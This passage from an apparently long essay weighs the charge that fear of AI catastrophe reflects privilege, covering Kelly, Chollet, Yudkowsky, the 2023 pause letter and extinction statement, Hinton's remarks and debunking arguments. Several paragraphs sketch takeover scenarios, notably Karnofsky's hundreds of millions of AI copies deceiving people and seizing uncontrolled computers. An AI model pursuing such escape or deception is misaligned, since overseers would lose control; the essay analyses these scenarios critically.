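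Cave then argues that if the clever have a right to rule, a superintelligent machine has the best claim of all. Affluent white men have the most to lose, because for centuries their supposed intelligence has justified their position. They would have to give way to the machines or give up the belief that justifies their rank. Cave suggests that people outside that elite might be less worried, because people who claim to be superior already oppress them.

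The history explains why someone might find it natural for intelligence to bring power. But Cave has no evidence that people who fear AI hold this old belief more strongly than others, and he offers the connection as a line of enquiry. He cites a study by Sarah-Jane Leslie and colleagues, who found that academic fields whose members think success requires sheer brilliance, including computer science, have fewer women and fewer African Americans. This is evidence about who enters a field, but the researchers did not ask anyone about AI.

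No published study appears to have tested whether people who prize intelligence more also worry more about AI. A good study would compare people in the same profession, asking how far they think intelligence determines what a person can achieve and how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. For now there are only examples, and they exist on both sides. Pinker, Chollet, Chiang and Cegłowski also do intellectual work for a living, and they reject the fear.

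A professor's pride in his mind could make him fear a cleverer machine, but it could also make him deny that one could exist. Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* predicted that intellectual people would be especially reluctant to accept that machines could think, because "they value the power of thinking more highly than others" and base their belief in human superiority on it.

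### What thinking cannot do by itself

Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, mentions the psychology of people who prize intelligence only once, in an aside about "guys who like to think". The rest of his essay is about how the world works. He coined the word "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that only a lack of thinking power holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading every paper on the subject, because the papers don't contain the answer. Someone has to experiment on living cells, which takes time because cells can't be sped up. Even physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's, he says, would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

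Kelly argues against replacing the experiments with computer simulations, because a simulation runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body does. He is right about cells, since biologists often don't know which details they can safely omit. But astronomers can calculate in moments where a planet will be in a hundred years, because they need to know little about it beyond its mass and motion. How long a thinker has to wait for experiments therefore depends on the subject. A superintelligence would make slow progress on ageing, but it would need much less laboratory work to break into computers or deceive people.

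Kelly also denies that intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could overtake us. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, and a calculator is better than people at arithmetic. He doubts that any one machine will ever outdo people at everything they do. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, rejects his conclusion and considers it almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours. Even if Kelly is right, the danger doesn't require one machine that is best at everything. Tractors replaced horses on farms without matching everything a horse can do, such as eating grass and having foals.

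He accepts that AI will speed up science and puts the chance of a takeover low but above zero. He compares a takeover to an asteroid strike, which is worth some preparation but shouldn't govern our plans for everything else.

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017), François Chollet, the engineer who created the machine-learning software Keras, argues that intelligence always depends on a body, an environment and a culture. He writes that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human intelligence. He also argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing across all possible problems.

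Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which credits Chollet with mostly keeping to the arguments themselves. He answers the theorem with a coin that may be biased. Suppose you have seen M heads and N tails, and you began with no idea how biased the coin was. A rule that goes back to Laplace puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

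Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads by adding one to the number of heads and dividing by the number of tosses plus two, so 150 heads and 75 tails give 151/227, or about two thirds. Someone who thinks every possible sequence of tosses is equally likely will still put the chance of heads at one half after a thousand heads in a row, because on his assumption past tosses carry no information about the next one. Laplace's rule predicts slightly worse than he does if the coin is fair and far better if it is biased. The no-free-lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, and most of those worlds have no patterns to learn. Our world is full of patterns, so some ways of learning are more general here than others, and Yudkowsky points out that people have walked on the Moon while octopuses have not.

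This answers the objection based on the theorem, but it doesn't show how much a very general learner could achieve. To show that, Yudkowsky points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that in 2017 learned to play Go better than any human after three days of training, without studying human games. Go is a favourable case because a computer can simulate the whole game, so the program could play against itself as fast as its hardware allowed, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

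Chollet's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that systems can improve themselves and that it is possible to speed up any kind of problem-solving. But he argues that no system exists in isolation, so when one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. Chiang takes a similar view in a later *New Yorker* essay, which Olsen summarises in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. One of Chiang's examples is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A better compiler can translate itself and so run faster, but repeating the process doesn't keep making it faster.

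If these critics are right, AI will improve over years rather than over a weekend, and people will have more time to notice what is going wrong. But AI may still improve past the point at which people can control the result.

Richards and colleagues argue that an AI would need people to survive, because people mine the metals, make the chips, build the power stations and lay the cables. Until machines can do all of this, a superintelligence that killed humanity would also destroy its own supplies, and presumably it would know that. They think full automation is a long way off and that each major step towards it gives people a chance to intervene. They acknowledge that an AI might manipulate people into doing its building for it, and recommend better defences against manipulation.

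This is a good argument against a sudden extinction, but a weaker one against humans losing control. Farmers depend on their cattle and keep them alive, but the cattle have no say in how they are kept. Chances to intervene also help only if people take them, and companies can make money by automating the next step instead.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that researchers have often neglected these practical limits. Many of the papers described AI in human terms, as a rival or even a conscious being, and few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. That lends some support to Pinker's suspicion that people picture a machine with a human character. But Bareis and colleagues searched only two academic databases, and they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. The best-known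 replies to the charge appeared in a book and on a blog.

### Speed, numbers and copies

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which shares its title with his earlier essay, distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence could take. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A mind running ten thousand times faster than ours could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, perhaps in ways that we could not understand.

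The charge of overrating intelligence applies best to quality superintelligence, because we have to imagine a mind smarter than any known genius and then guess what it could do. Speed superintelligence is easier to understand but is open to Kelly's objection, since a month-long experiment would seem to last more than eight hundred years to a mind that thinks ten thousand times faster than ours. Bostrom accepts this and expects that such a mind would prefer to work with digital objects.

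The desert island example supports Bostrom's case when applied to collective superintelligence. Cegłowski and Chollet say human power comes from a civilisation of many cooperating people, not from any single brain. If so, anyone who can copy a capable AI worker a million times has a way to build something like a civilisation. The copies wouldn't have to be geniuses, though they would still need mines and factories.

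Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in his 2022 blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could overpower humanity through their numbers, even without superintelligence. He supposes that a company has trained an AI about as capable as a skilled person. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so by his estimate the computers that trained the first one could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is many more than the number of people who work in science or serve in any army. If the copies shared an aim that conflicted with ours, they could earn money online, hire or deceive people to act for them, and get hold of computers that their makers did not control. They could then do research and build machines of their own.

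This argument doesn't depend on admiring intelligence, since someone who thinks little of it would still worry about an enemy with several hundred million competent workers who need no sleep. It does depend on other assumptions, such as that AI reaches human level across the board, that the copies would work together against their makers, and that nobody would notice in time to switch off the data centres. Karnofsky disagrees with Richards and colleagues about the last assumption. They think AI's dependence on human-run machinery gives people a series of chances to stop it, while he thinks a large enough population of AIs could get round that dependence with human help.

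### Evidence from persuasion and the laboratory

A disembodied AI would have to persuade or pay people to help it. Cegłowski thought it could no more control us than Hawking could control his cat. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported evidence against this. AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

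The comparison with a physicist and a cat is poor because people and AI systems share a language. The result is strong evidence that intelligence without a body can get people to act. Thinkism should also distort forecasts least on tasks like this one, since persuasion needs no laboratory and the persuader finds out at once whether it has worked. But giving to charity is a small favour, and a person who can be talked into a donation may still refuse to help a machine take over a power station. The study did not test anything like that.

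A trial in laboratory biology gave a different result. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They spent several weeks on tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. Some could use the internet and leading AI models, and the others could use only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core series of tasks, against nearly 7 per cent of those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, growing living cells in a dish, 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, though chance could explain this difference too.

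Kelly could fairly claim this as support. The models had a great deal of knowledge about biology, but that did not make up for the beginners' lack of hands-on practice. However, the trial was small, and so few people finished the whole series that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have followed. Nor does it show how much AI could help people who already have the skill. A harder test of thinkism would compare experiments planned by an AI with experiments planned by human scientists, using trained technicians of equal skill to carry out both.

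## How the charge was used against the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement

Crawford and Cegłowski wrote about superintelligence when few people outside technology had an opinion on it. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the spring of 2023, people who feared an AI catastrophe collected signatures for two appeals to governments and the public. Both times, some critics replied that this fear was a luxury of the privileged, though most objections had other grounds.

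### The pause letter

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter's opening, reproduced in Stein-Perlman's *FLI open letter* (2023), warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" from systems that can compete with human intelligence. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want a ban on AI research or the withdrawal of products already on the market.

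More than 1,800 people had signed the letter by the end of that week, including Musk, Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. The Decoder noted that Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, had also signed, so a person could think poorly of the technology and still want a pause. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies with the most to lose from a pause, did not sign.

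The institute cited a dozen pieces of research in support. One was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings words together based on how often they occur together, without understanding them. The paper warned that such programs absorb the prejudices of the internet text they learn from. It also led to Gebru's departure from Google, where she and Mitchell had led the ethics team. According to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), Google wanted its employees' names off the paper, and Gebru said she would consider resigning if the company did not meet her conditions. Google then announced that she had resigned, but Gebru says it fired her.

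The four women were therefore surprised to find their paper used to support a letter about runaway machines. DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google, published their reply on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people recognise machine-made images and text. Their main complaint was about hype. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes chatbots look more capable than they are, so people trust them too much and blame the software for what its makers did. They also attributed the letter's priorities to longtermism, and said it ignored the companies that exploit workers and take people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the growing power of a few firms. They wanted laws that force companies to disclose what data they train on, and a say for the people affected, such as migrants at borders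 with automated surveillance, artists whose work companies have copied, and workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' output.

The four mention privilege only once in this reply, when they refuse to adjust to "the priorities of a few privileged individuals". These individuals are the people who decide what to build, so the complaint is about their power and would apply even if none of them had ever worried about extinction. Many of the letter's signatories could have agreed with it, since the letter itself objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", a line the four quoted with approval.

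The four critics went too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, including synthetic media. Its signatories had asked whether machines should flood the world's information channels with propaganda, and had proposed watermarking as a remedy. But the critics were right that the letter left out exploited labour and the data that companies had taken without permission.

Mitchell appealed to privilege more directly, saying in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She also said that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and told a story that benefited the institute's supporters, and that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied that people should take both short-term and long-term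 risks seriously. If he meant it, he was not ignoring present harms, though he had just organised a campaign that focused mostly elsewhere. Mitchell's remark is a fair criticism of that choice, but it doesn't bear on whether the systems would be dangerous.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, also objected to how the institute had used her work, but she said nothing about privilege. She too feared a catastrophe, and had argued that AI could make nuclear war or climate change more dangerous without reaching human intelligence. She thought the Hollywood version of AI catastrophe was drawing attention away from other risks.

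A journalist made the charge most bluntly. *The Unbearable White Maleness of AI*, an essay in DAME, blames the pause letter's "vague hand-wringing" on people from the most privileged groups, who it says are less able to empathise with others because of their position. It groups the men who want a pause with the men who think a pause would be a disaster, arguing that both assume people must either conquer AI or surrender to it. The comparison is perceptive, but it undermines the essay's explanation, because the same privilege would have to produce both the terror and the excitement.

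### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a California non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 people had signed it. This time the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with him and had just left Google.

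The Center for AI Safety offered no argument for its one-sentence statement on extinction. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* instead listed the signatories' honours, noting that they included three Turing Award winners and the writers of the standard textbooks. In the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, the Center hoped the statement would bring extinction further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can voice in public without looking like cranks. When the evidence for a claim is a list of people who endorse it, critics are entitled to ask who those people are and what they stand to gain.

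Most critics asked what the signatories stood to gain. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) also raised the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy. Bender, whose tweet Goudarzi (2023) quoted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compared the signatories to villains from *Scooby-Doo*. In her view, the "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from their data theft, their energy use and the biases in their products. Goudarzi asked why anyone so frightened of a technology would keep releasing it. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that naming a hypothetical danger alongside pandemics makes it sound equally real. She also called the statement misdirection that kept the public from thinking about bias and consent.

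The fullest reply to the extinction statement was *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), by the philosopher Seth Lazar, the programmer Jeremy Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. They granted that recent progress might have made extinction more likely, but denied that preventing it was a global priority. They argued that a malicious or reckless person could do terrible harm with an AI's help long before an AI could do it alone. They also thought that the industry leaders who had signed were the people best placed to use AI to gather wealth and power, and that the rules these leaders wanted against future rogue systems would entrench their position.

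Lazar and colleagues then argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. If they believed the danger depended on some further scientific advance, harms already under way were more urgent. A researcher can answer this argument if they think the danger is probably years off but the defences will also take years to build, or if they don't know how long there is. A company head has more trouble answering it, because he can stop building the thing he fears, or at least say why he won't.

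Later events support the suspicion about the companies. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares three documents. Musk is the only AI company head it names as a supporter of the pause letter, which demanded a halt. The leaders of all the major companies signed the extinction statement, which made no specific demands. In October 2025 a third statement called for restrictions on the development of superintelligence. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, along with public figures from across politics and religion, but no head of an AI company had signed by the end of the month. Business interests explain this split better than privilege does, since Hinton and the executives are all privileged.

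### Who signed the statement

The list of signatories can be used to check the composition claim, at least for the people the public heard from in 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives each person's name, post and usually employer, and by late 2024 it had about 690 names. The table sorts them by gender and by the type and location of their employer, so Hinton, who is British, counts as Canadian. Gender was judged from first names and, for well-known people, from public information. The figures for the full list are approximate, and the first column covers only the 50 people at the top of the Center for AI Safety's page.

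| | First 50 names | Full list of about 690 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 12 | About 100 |
| Employer in the United States, Britain or Canada | 41 | About three quarters |
| Employer in Asia, Africa or Latin America | 6 | About 55 |
| University or research institute | 22 | Over half |
| Company | 22 | About three in ten |

The critics were right that the extinction statement's signatories are mostly men. Roughly one in seven is a woman, close to the share Jack Clark counted at the 2015 NIPS conference, and the list looks about as male as the field. Nobody has made a similar count of AI researchers who declined to sign, so the list can't show whether men in the field are more inclined than women to fear AI catastrophe.

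"Technologists" fits less well. Academics outnumber company staff by nearly two to one on the full list, and many of them study physics, philosophy, law or medicine. Other signatories include a former prime minister of Nepal, a former president of Estonia, an Apollo astronaut and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. But more than 100 signatories gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic as their employer. Company staff also make up a much larger share of the first 50 names than of the rest, so the industry was prominent at the top of the page. The list doesn't record race or wealth, and surnames are not a reliable guide to either.

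Signing was also voluntary, and the organisers wanted famous people, so the list reflects whom the Center could reach more than who worries. Still, it includes people who don't fit the charge. One was Marian Croak, a Black engineer who ran Google's centre for responsible AI, a job the company gave her after the row over Gebru. Another was Dori-Hacohen, who had complained about the pause letter in March and was on the Center for AI Safety's list the day after the statement came out.

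### Hinton's remark about Gebru

Hinton gave critics of the extinction statement their best example in a CNN interview on 2 May, after the pause letter and before the statement. He was 75 and said he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. Jake Tapper asked him whether he now wished he had stood behind earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru. According to the transcript in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, Hinton answered that their concerns were rather different from his and that it's easier to speak out if you leave the company first. He added that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

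Mitchell told Fortune (2023) that she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out while he had power at Google, especially after Gebru lost her job. She called it "a privilege" that he could jump past the discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography that were already hurting people. Meredith Whittaker, who had founded AI Now with Crawford and was now president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told Fast Company that Hinton was on an "autumn-years redemption tour" after failing to show up when younger colleagues took real risks. Hasnain's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'* reposts an excerpt from the same interview, in which she called his comparison of present harms with superintelligence "stunning", because present harms fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and other marginalized people. She took him to mean that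 these harms were not existential for him, a rich man, but that a superintelligence would be, because men like him would no longer be in charge.

Whittaker repeats Crawford's apex predator argument, but she drops the "perhaps" and applies it to Hinton by name. She offers no evidence about his motives beyond the remark itself, and he gives a different reason for his change of mind. Hinton had long thought that machines would need 30 to 50 years or more to overtake people. He changed his mind over a few months, after seeing what models like GPT-4 could do and concluding that computers may learn better than brains, since thousands of copies of one model can each study different data and pool what they learn. He was eminent, male and white throughout those decades, so those traits can't explain why he became afraid when he did. A defender of the charge could reply that privilege explains why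 he ranked this fear above others once he had it, which is a more modest claim.

Hinton and his critics were also using "existential" in different senses. He meant a threat to the existence of humanity, and by Bostrom's definition he was right, since biased software will not kill everyone. Whittaker meant a threat to somebody's life or livelihood. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* reproduces another excerpt, in which she complains that existential arguments amount to waiting until "the people who are most privileged now" are in danger before counting a risk as big enough to care about. That is a good objection to anyone who would put off dealing with low-paid workers' problems until superintelligence is safe, but Hinton did not propose this.

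But Tapper had asked about Hinton's conduct towards colleagues, and ranking the dangers doesn't answer that. One can think extinction is the graver problem and still defend a researcher whom a company pushes out over a paper. Hinton's remark that speaking is easier after you leave was true but unfortunate. He left at an age when most people have retired, with his reputation secure, and appeared on the front page of The New York Times. Gebru spent the months after her exit hiring lawyers and fending off stalkers. Mitchell and Whittaker had good evidence on this point. Whatever the merits of Hinton's warning, privilege made it easier for him to give it and be heard.

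Rolling Stone's profile of five women who had criticised AI, published that August, brought the quarrel to a wider public. The version in Rolling Stone India changes the CNN quotation slightly, so that Hinton speaks of Gebru's ideas rather than the whistleblowers' concerns. It also reports that he stood by the comparison when the magazine asked him about it. He said the possibility of machines replacing people as "the apex intelligence" was a more serious threat to humanity, but added that bias and discrimination were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". The profile summarises this as caring more about his hypothetical than about present reality, omitting his call for urgency. He also said that he had never dealt with Gebru at Google, and that colleagues he trusted disagreed about her dismissal.

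The same profile contains the most complete 2023 version of the charge. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethics team until Musk bought the company, said it was unsurprising that "Doomers" share a certain race, gender and income. She said they rarely suffer from structural inequality because they are wealthy, white or male enough to escape it, and so they think the world's biggest problem is whether AI could set off a nuclear weapon. The example doesn't suit her argument, because a nuclear war would affect people of all incomes, and Dori-Hacohen, who had criticised the pause letter, also worried about AI and nuclear war.

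### What the charge did in the argument

| Critic | Appeal to privilege | Other grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The four *Stochastic Parrots* authors | One phrase, about the people who build AI | Hype, neglect of present harms, longtermism, corporate power |
| Mitchell, in interviews | Yes | Unsupported assumptions, vague terms, benefit to the institute's supporters |
| DAME | Yes | Exploitation of poorer countries, doubts that AI is intelligent |
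| Dori-Hacohen | No | AI can worsen other catastrophes without human-level intelligence |
| Bender, on the statement | No, apart from the phrase "AI bros" | Distraction from the industry's practices |
| Luccioni | No | Borrowed credibility, misdirection |
| Lazar, Howard and Narayanan | No, though they wanted under-represented groups heard | Lack of urgency, misuse by people, concentrated power |
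| Whittaker | Yes | Corporate control, Hinton's lack of solidarity |
| Chowdhury | Yes | The companies' claim that only they can fix the danger |

The people who appealed to privilege were mostly challenging the idea that prizes in computer science make someone an authority on what AI will do to society. Hinton himself admitted that he was no expert on regulation. The critics' alternative qualification, having found faults in real systems and suffered for reporting them, is a serious one. Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had shown that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time and that of white men only 0.8 per cent of the time. That work makes them good people to ask first about whether to believe a company's assurances about a product. But neither an audit of face software nor a Turing Award is much of a credential for judging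 whether a machine cleverer than people would escape their control.

People also argued about expertise without mentioning privilege. That May, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist not related to Margaret, suggested on Twitter that cognitive scientists, who know something about human intelligence, might be better than AI researchers at judging when machines would surpass it. Hinton replied that he was a cognitive scientist.

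Anger at Hinton also drew readers to warnings that had come before his. Rolling Stone wrote about Safiya Noble, who had shown years earlier that a Google search for "Black girls" returned racist pornography. It also wrote about Seeta Peña Gangadharan, whose team had interviewed a homeless woman whom a scoring system in Los Angeles repeatedly denied housing. Content moderators in Kenya, some of whom took home as little as $1.32 an hour, had watched videos of murder and child abuse so that ChatGPT could learn what to filter out. The spread of ChatGPT would have drawn some attention to these stories anyway, but the contrast with a famous scientist's late change of mind gave journalists a reason to tell them.

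The profile gives the sex, race and income of the people who fear superintelligence and states that language models are not sentient and never will be, but it omits Hinton's reasons for concern. He had given MIT Technology Review a version of the instrumental convergence argument, which does not require AI to be sentient. Chowdhury did answer on the merits, saying that a language model is only "spicy autocorrect", but readers could not weigh her answer against Hinton's argument because the two did not appear side by side.

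Nobody knows how many readers skipped the argument in this way. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people dismiss a warning after hearing that privileged people gave it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments instead tested whether reading about an AI catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. The statement's organisers had also given readers a way to skip the argument, because readers could accept the danger simply because Hinton had signed.

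### Bender's objection to the word "schism"

By the summer, journalists were describing a split between AI safety and AI ethics. In *Talking about a ‘schism’ is ahistorical*, Bender (2023) says she told two reporters who asked about the split that this description got the history wrong. She argued that the groups could not have split because they had never been one. She saw them as two separate traditions, only one of which deserved to be called scholarship, and thought reporters had forced them into a debate.

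Bender's objection is more basic than the charge of privilege and in some tension with it. Mitchell and Whittaker treated Hinton as a colleague who had let them down, which implies they had expected him to be on their side. Bender denied that the two groups had ever been on the same side. If she was right, a newspaper that presents Gebru and Hinton as two opposing schools of thought misleads its readers, whoever has the better argument.

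She was largely right that the two fields had separate origins. Her claim that only one side was scholarship was weaker even then, seven years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and is weaker still now that the main conferences accept more safety papers than ethics papers. The two groups were also less separate than she suggested. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe them as overlapping communities and call the division a false binary. Dori-Hacohen and Croak are hard to place on either side.

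Some onlookers were more concerned with who gained from the quarrel than with the history. In May, six days before the extinction statement, the Carnegie Council's *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023) warned that natural allies were "at each other's throats", and that vested interests can more easily brush aside a field that looks divided.

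## The reply that a belief's origin does not settle its truth

The discount claim is that people should give warnings of AI catastrophe less weight because of who gives them. Defenders of the warnings usually reply that this is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. In the 1940s C. S. Lewis mocked this habit with an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver. At five, Bulver hears his father maintain, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother answer, "Oh you say that because you are a man."

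### Testimony and argument

People still feel uneasy when they learn where their beliefs came from. *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (Srinivasan 2019) calls this "genealogical anxiety" and asks whether it is ever rational. Many twentieth-century philosophers thought it was not. Hans Reichenbach, writing in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin in 1933, insisted that how someone came to a theory is a separate question from whether the theory is well supported. Srinivasan reports that Reichenbach seems to have been answering the Nazis, who condemned theories, including his own, for their Jewish origin.

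Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) gives the example of Karl Marx, who had an agonising skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Some people have suggested that his views on alienation came from it. Even if they did, anyone who wants to reject those views has to find a fault in Marx's reasons.

But origins do sometimes matter. Vavova (2016) points out in *Irrelevant Influences* that someone who discovers that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine ought to doubt it. Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, also accepts that origins matter. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, on Read the Sequences, he gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. We trust its moves because we understand how the program searches for them, although we can't follow the search ourselves.

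Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony from argument. A person's character and circumstances matter when they ask you to take their word for something, but you can check the logic of an argument without knowing who made it. The textbook chapter *Fallacies of relevance* defends a lawyer who tells the court that a witness cheated on her taxes, because the jury has to decide whether to believe the witness.

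The 2023 extinction statement was testimony, because it listed signatories and gave no argument. A reader who has never heard of Bostrom can still look for a flaw in the instrumental convergence argument. But most people lack the time and training to check it, so they have to rely on someone's word. The claim that the warners' privilege is a reason to discount their warnings is most reasonable when it is about how far these people should trust the warners.

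### What a debunking argument has to show

A critic who wants to use the origin of a belief against it needs a debunking argument. Kahane sets out its form:

1. Some cause explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That cause is "off track", meaning that it doesn't tend to lead people to the truth.
3. So the person is not justified in holding the belief.

Tossing a coin to decide what to believe does not track the truth. Neither does a doting mother's admiration for whatever her son does, since she would admire the opposite just as much.

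Every belief has some irrelevant causes, and most of them are harmless. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. An irrelevant cause undermines a belief only if it explains the belief so completely that evidence and reasoning played no part. Kahane adds that someone can get a belief from an irrelevant cause and later hold it for good reasons. Marx's illness might have given him the idea of alienation, but he could then have found good reasons for it and kept the belief because of them.

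Even a debunking argument that meets these conditions shows only that the person isn't justified in holding the belief, which may still be true.

### Applying the test to privilege

Crawford, Whittaker and Chowdhury each suggest that wealth, race or sex explains why some people fear superintelligence. To debunk the fear, they would have to show that these traits account for the belief itself. The weaker claim, that comfort gives people time to think about remote dangers, is plausible, but it only explains why they took up the question, as a lack of musical talent might explain why Einstein took up physics. They may still have examined the question carefully. The stronger claim also fits poorly with the prosperous technologists who dismiss the danger and with Hinton, who was just as privileged during the decades when he wasn't afraid.

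The critics would also have to show that privilege would have produced the fear whether or not the danger was real. As with the doting mother, it is fair to ask anyone who warns of catastrophe what evidence would make them less worried. Some people treat a disobedient AI as evidence of danger and an obedient one as evidence that it is hiding its aims. If nothing an AI did could reassure them, their fear, like the mother's admiration, does not depend on the facts. This is a good objection to those people, but it would apply equally to a poor woman who reasoned the same way.

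Srinivasan doubts that a critic can show that a belief is off track without assuming that it is wrong. Suppose a man tells her that she is a feminist only because leftists indoctrinated her. She can reply that she formed her views by reflecting on women's experiences. The man will object that she assumes her views are true when she calls this a good method, but he assumed they were false when he said she was indoctrinated. Likewise, a technologist who is told that he believes in AI risk because of his class will answer that the arguments convinced him, and the critic can't dismiss this answer without saying what is wrong with those arguments.

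Vavova is more hopeful. She thinks people should lower their confidence when they have a good reason to suspect a mistake, provided the reason doesn't depend on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. For example, the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study and later noticed that philosophers trained at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those trained at Harvard tended to reject it. Cohen thought the two universities equally good, so he had reason to worry that Oxford had misled him. If he had known that Harvard students were more likely to be swayed by a charismatic teacher, he could have worried less.

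If someone joins a circle of friends who all expect an AI catastrophe, and within a year comes to expect one too, he should worry about where his belief came from, as Cohen did. He would have the same reason to worry if his friends were all poor. To make the equivalent case against wealth, critics would need evidence that rich people are worse judges of technological danger than others, such as a record of failed warnings, and they haven't offered any.

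In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) discusses what he calls gray cases, in which learning about a belief's origin is worrying but doesn't justify giving the belief up. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe are probably in this position. A sensible response would be to go over the evidence again with people outside their circle.

Finally, the critics would have to show that no independent grounds for the fear remain. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out such grounds without mentioning who believes them. It cites instrumental convergence and the difficulty of saying exactly what we want a machine to do, a problem like that of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Each step of the argument is open to dispute, and earlier critics such as Chollet and Kelly disputed some of them without mentioning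 anyone's wealth.

Privilege may still influence the intuitions people use to connect the steps of the argument. Kahane thinks debunking matters most where people have only intuition left to rely on. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent is often relying on a feeling about how the steps combine, and people from similar backgrounds may share that feeling. The judgement that billions of possible future people should count as much as those alive now also rests partly on intuition. A critic would have a better chance of undermining these estimates and moral judgements than the argument as a whole.

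### What a successful debunking would achieve

Some invented numbers show how far a debunking argument can lower an estimate. Suppose a woman who has heard no warnings thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI poses a real danger of catastrophe. She believes that a certain group of experts would speak up with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.4 if it were not. Now she hears them warn. Her new estimate should be

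(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4) = 0.04 / 0.42,

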